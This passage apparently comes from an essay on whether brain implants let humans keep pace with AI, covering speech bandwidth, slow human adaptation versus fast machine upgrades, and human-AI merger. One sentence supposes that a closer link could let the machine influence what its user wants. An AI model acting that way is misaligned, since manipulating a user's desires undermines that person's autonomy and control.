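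That is a great benefit to her, but it does not put her ahead of anyone. Ordinary conversation is about 150 words a minute, and people who can already speak and type normally are falling behind AI. An implant that gave everyone faster access to a computer would save some time, but people would still have to understand what the computer produced.

Even with a much better connection, the brain would change slowly, while engineers could replace the machine every few months. The human share of the combined thinking would shrink unless the brain improved too. Engelbart's system, which used no implant, faced the same problem. A better connection might also give the machine a more direct way to influence what its user wanted.

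Merger could still create a different kind of tie, because an AI that ran only inside a person's head would depend on that person's survival and so have a reason to protect them. But AI systems in data centres would not have that reason, and they would have far more electricity and computing power.
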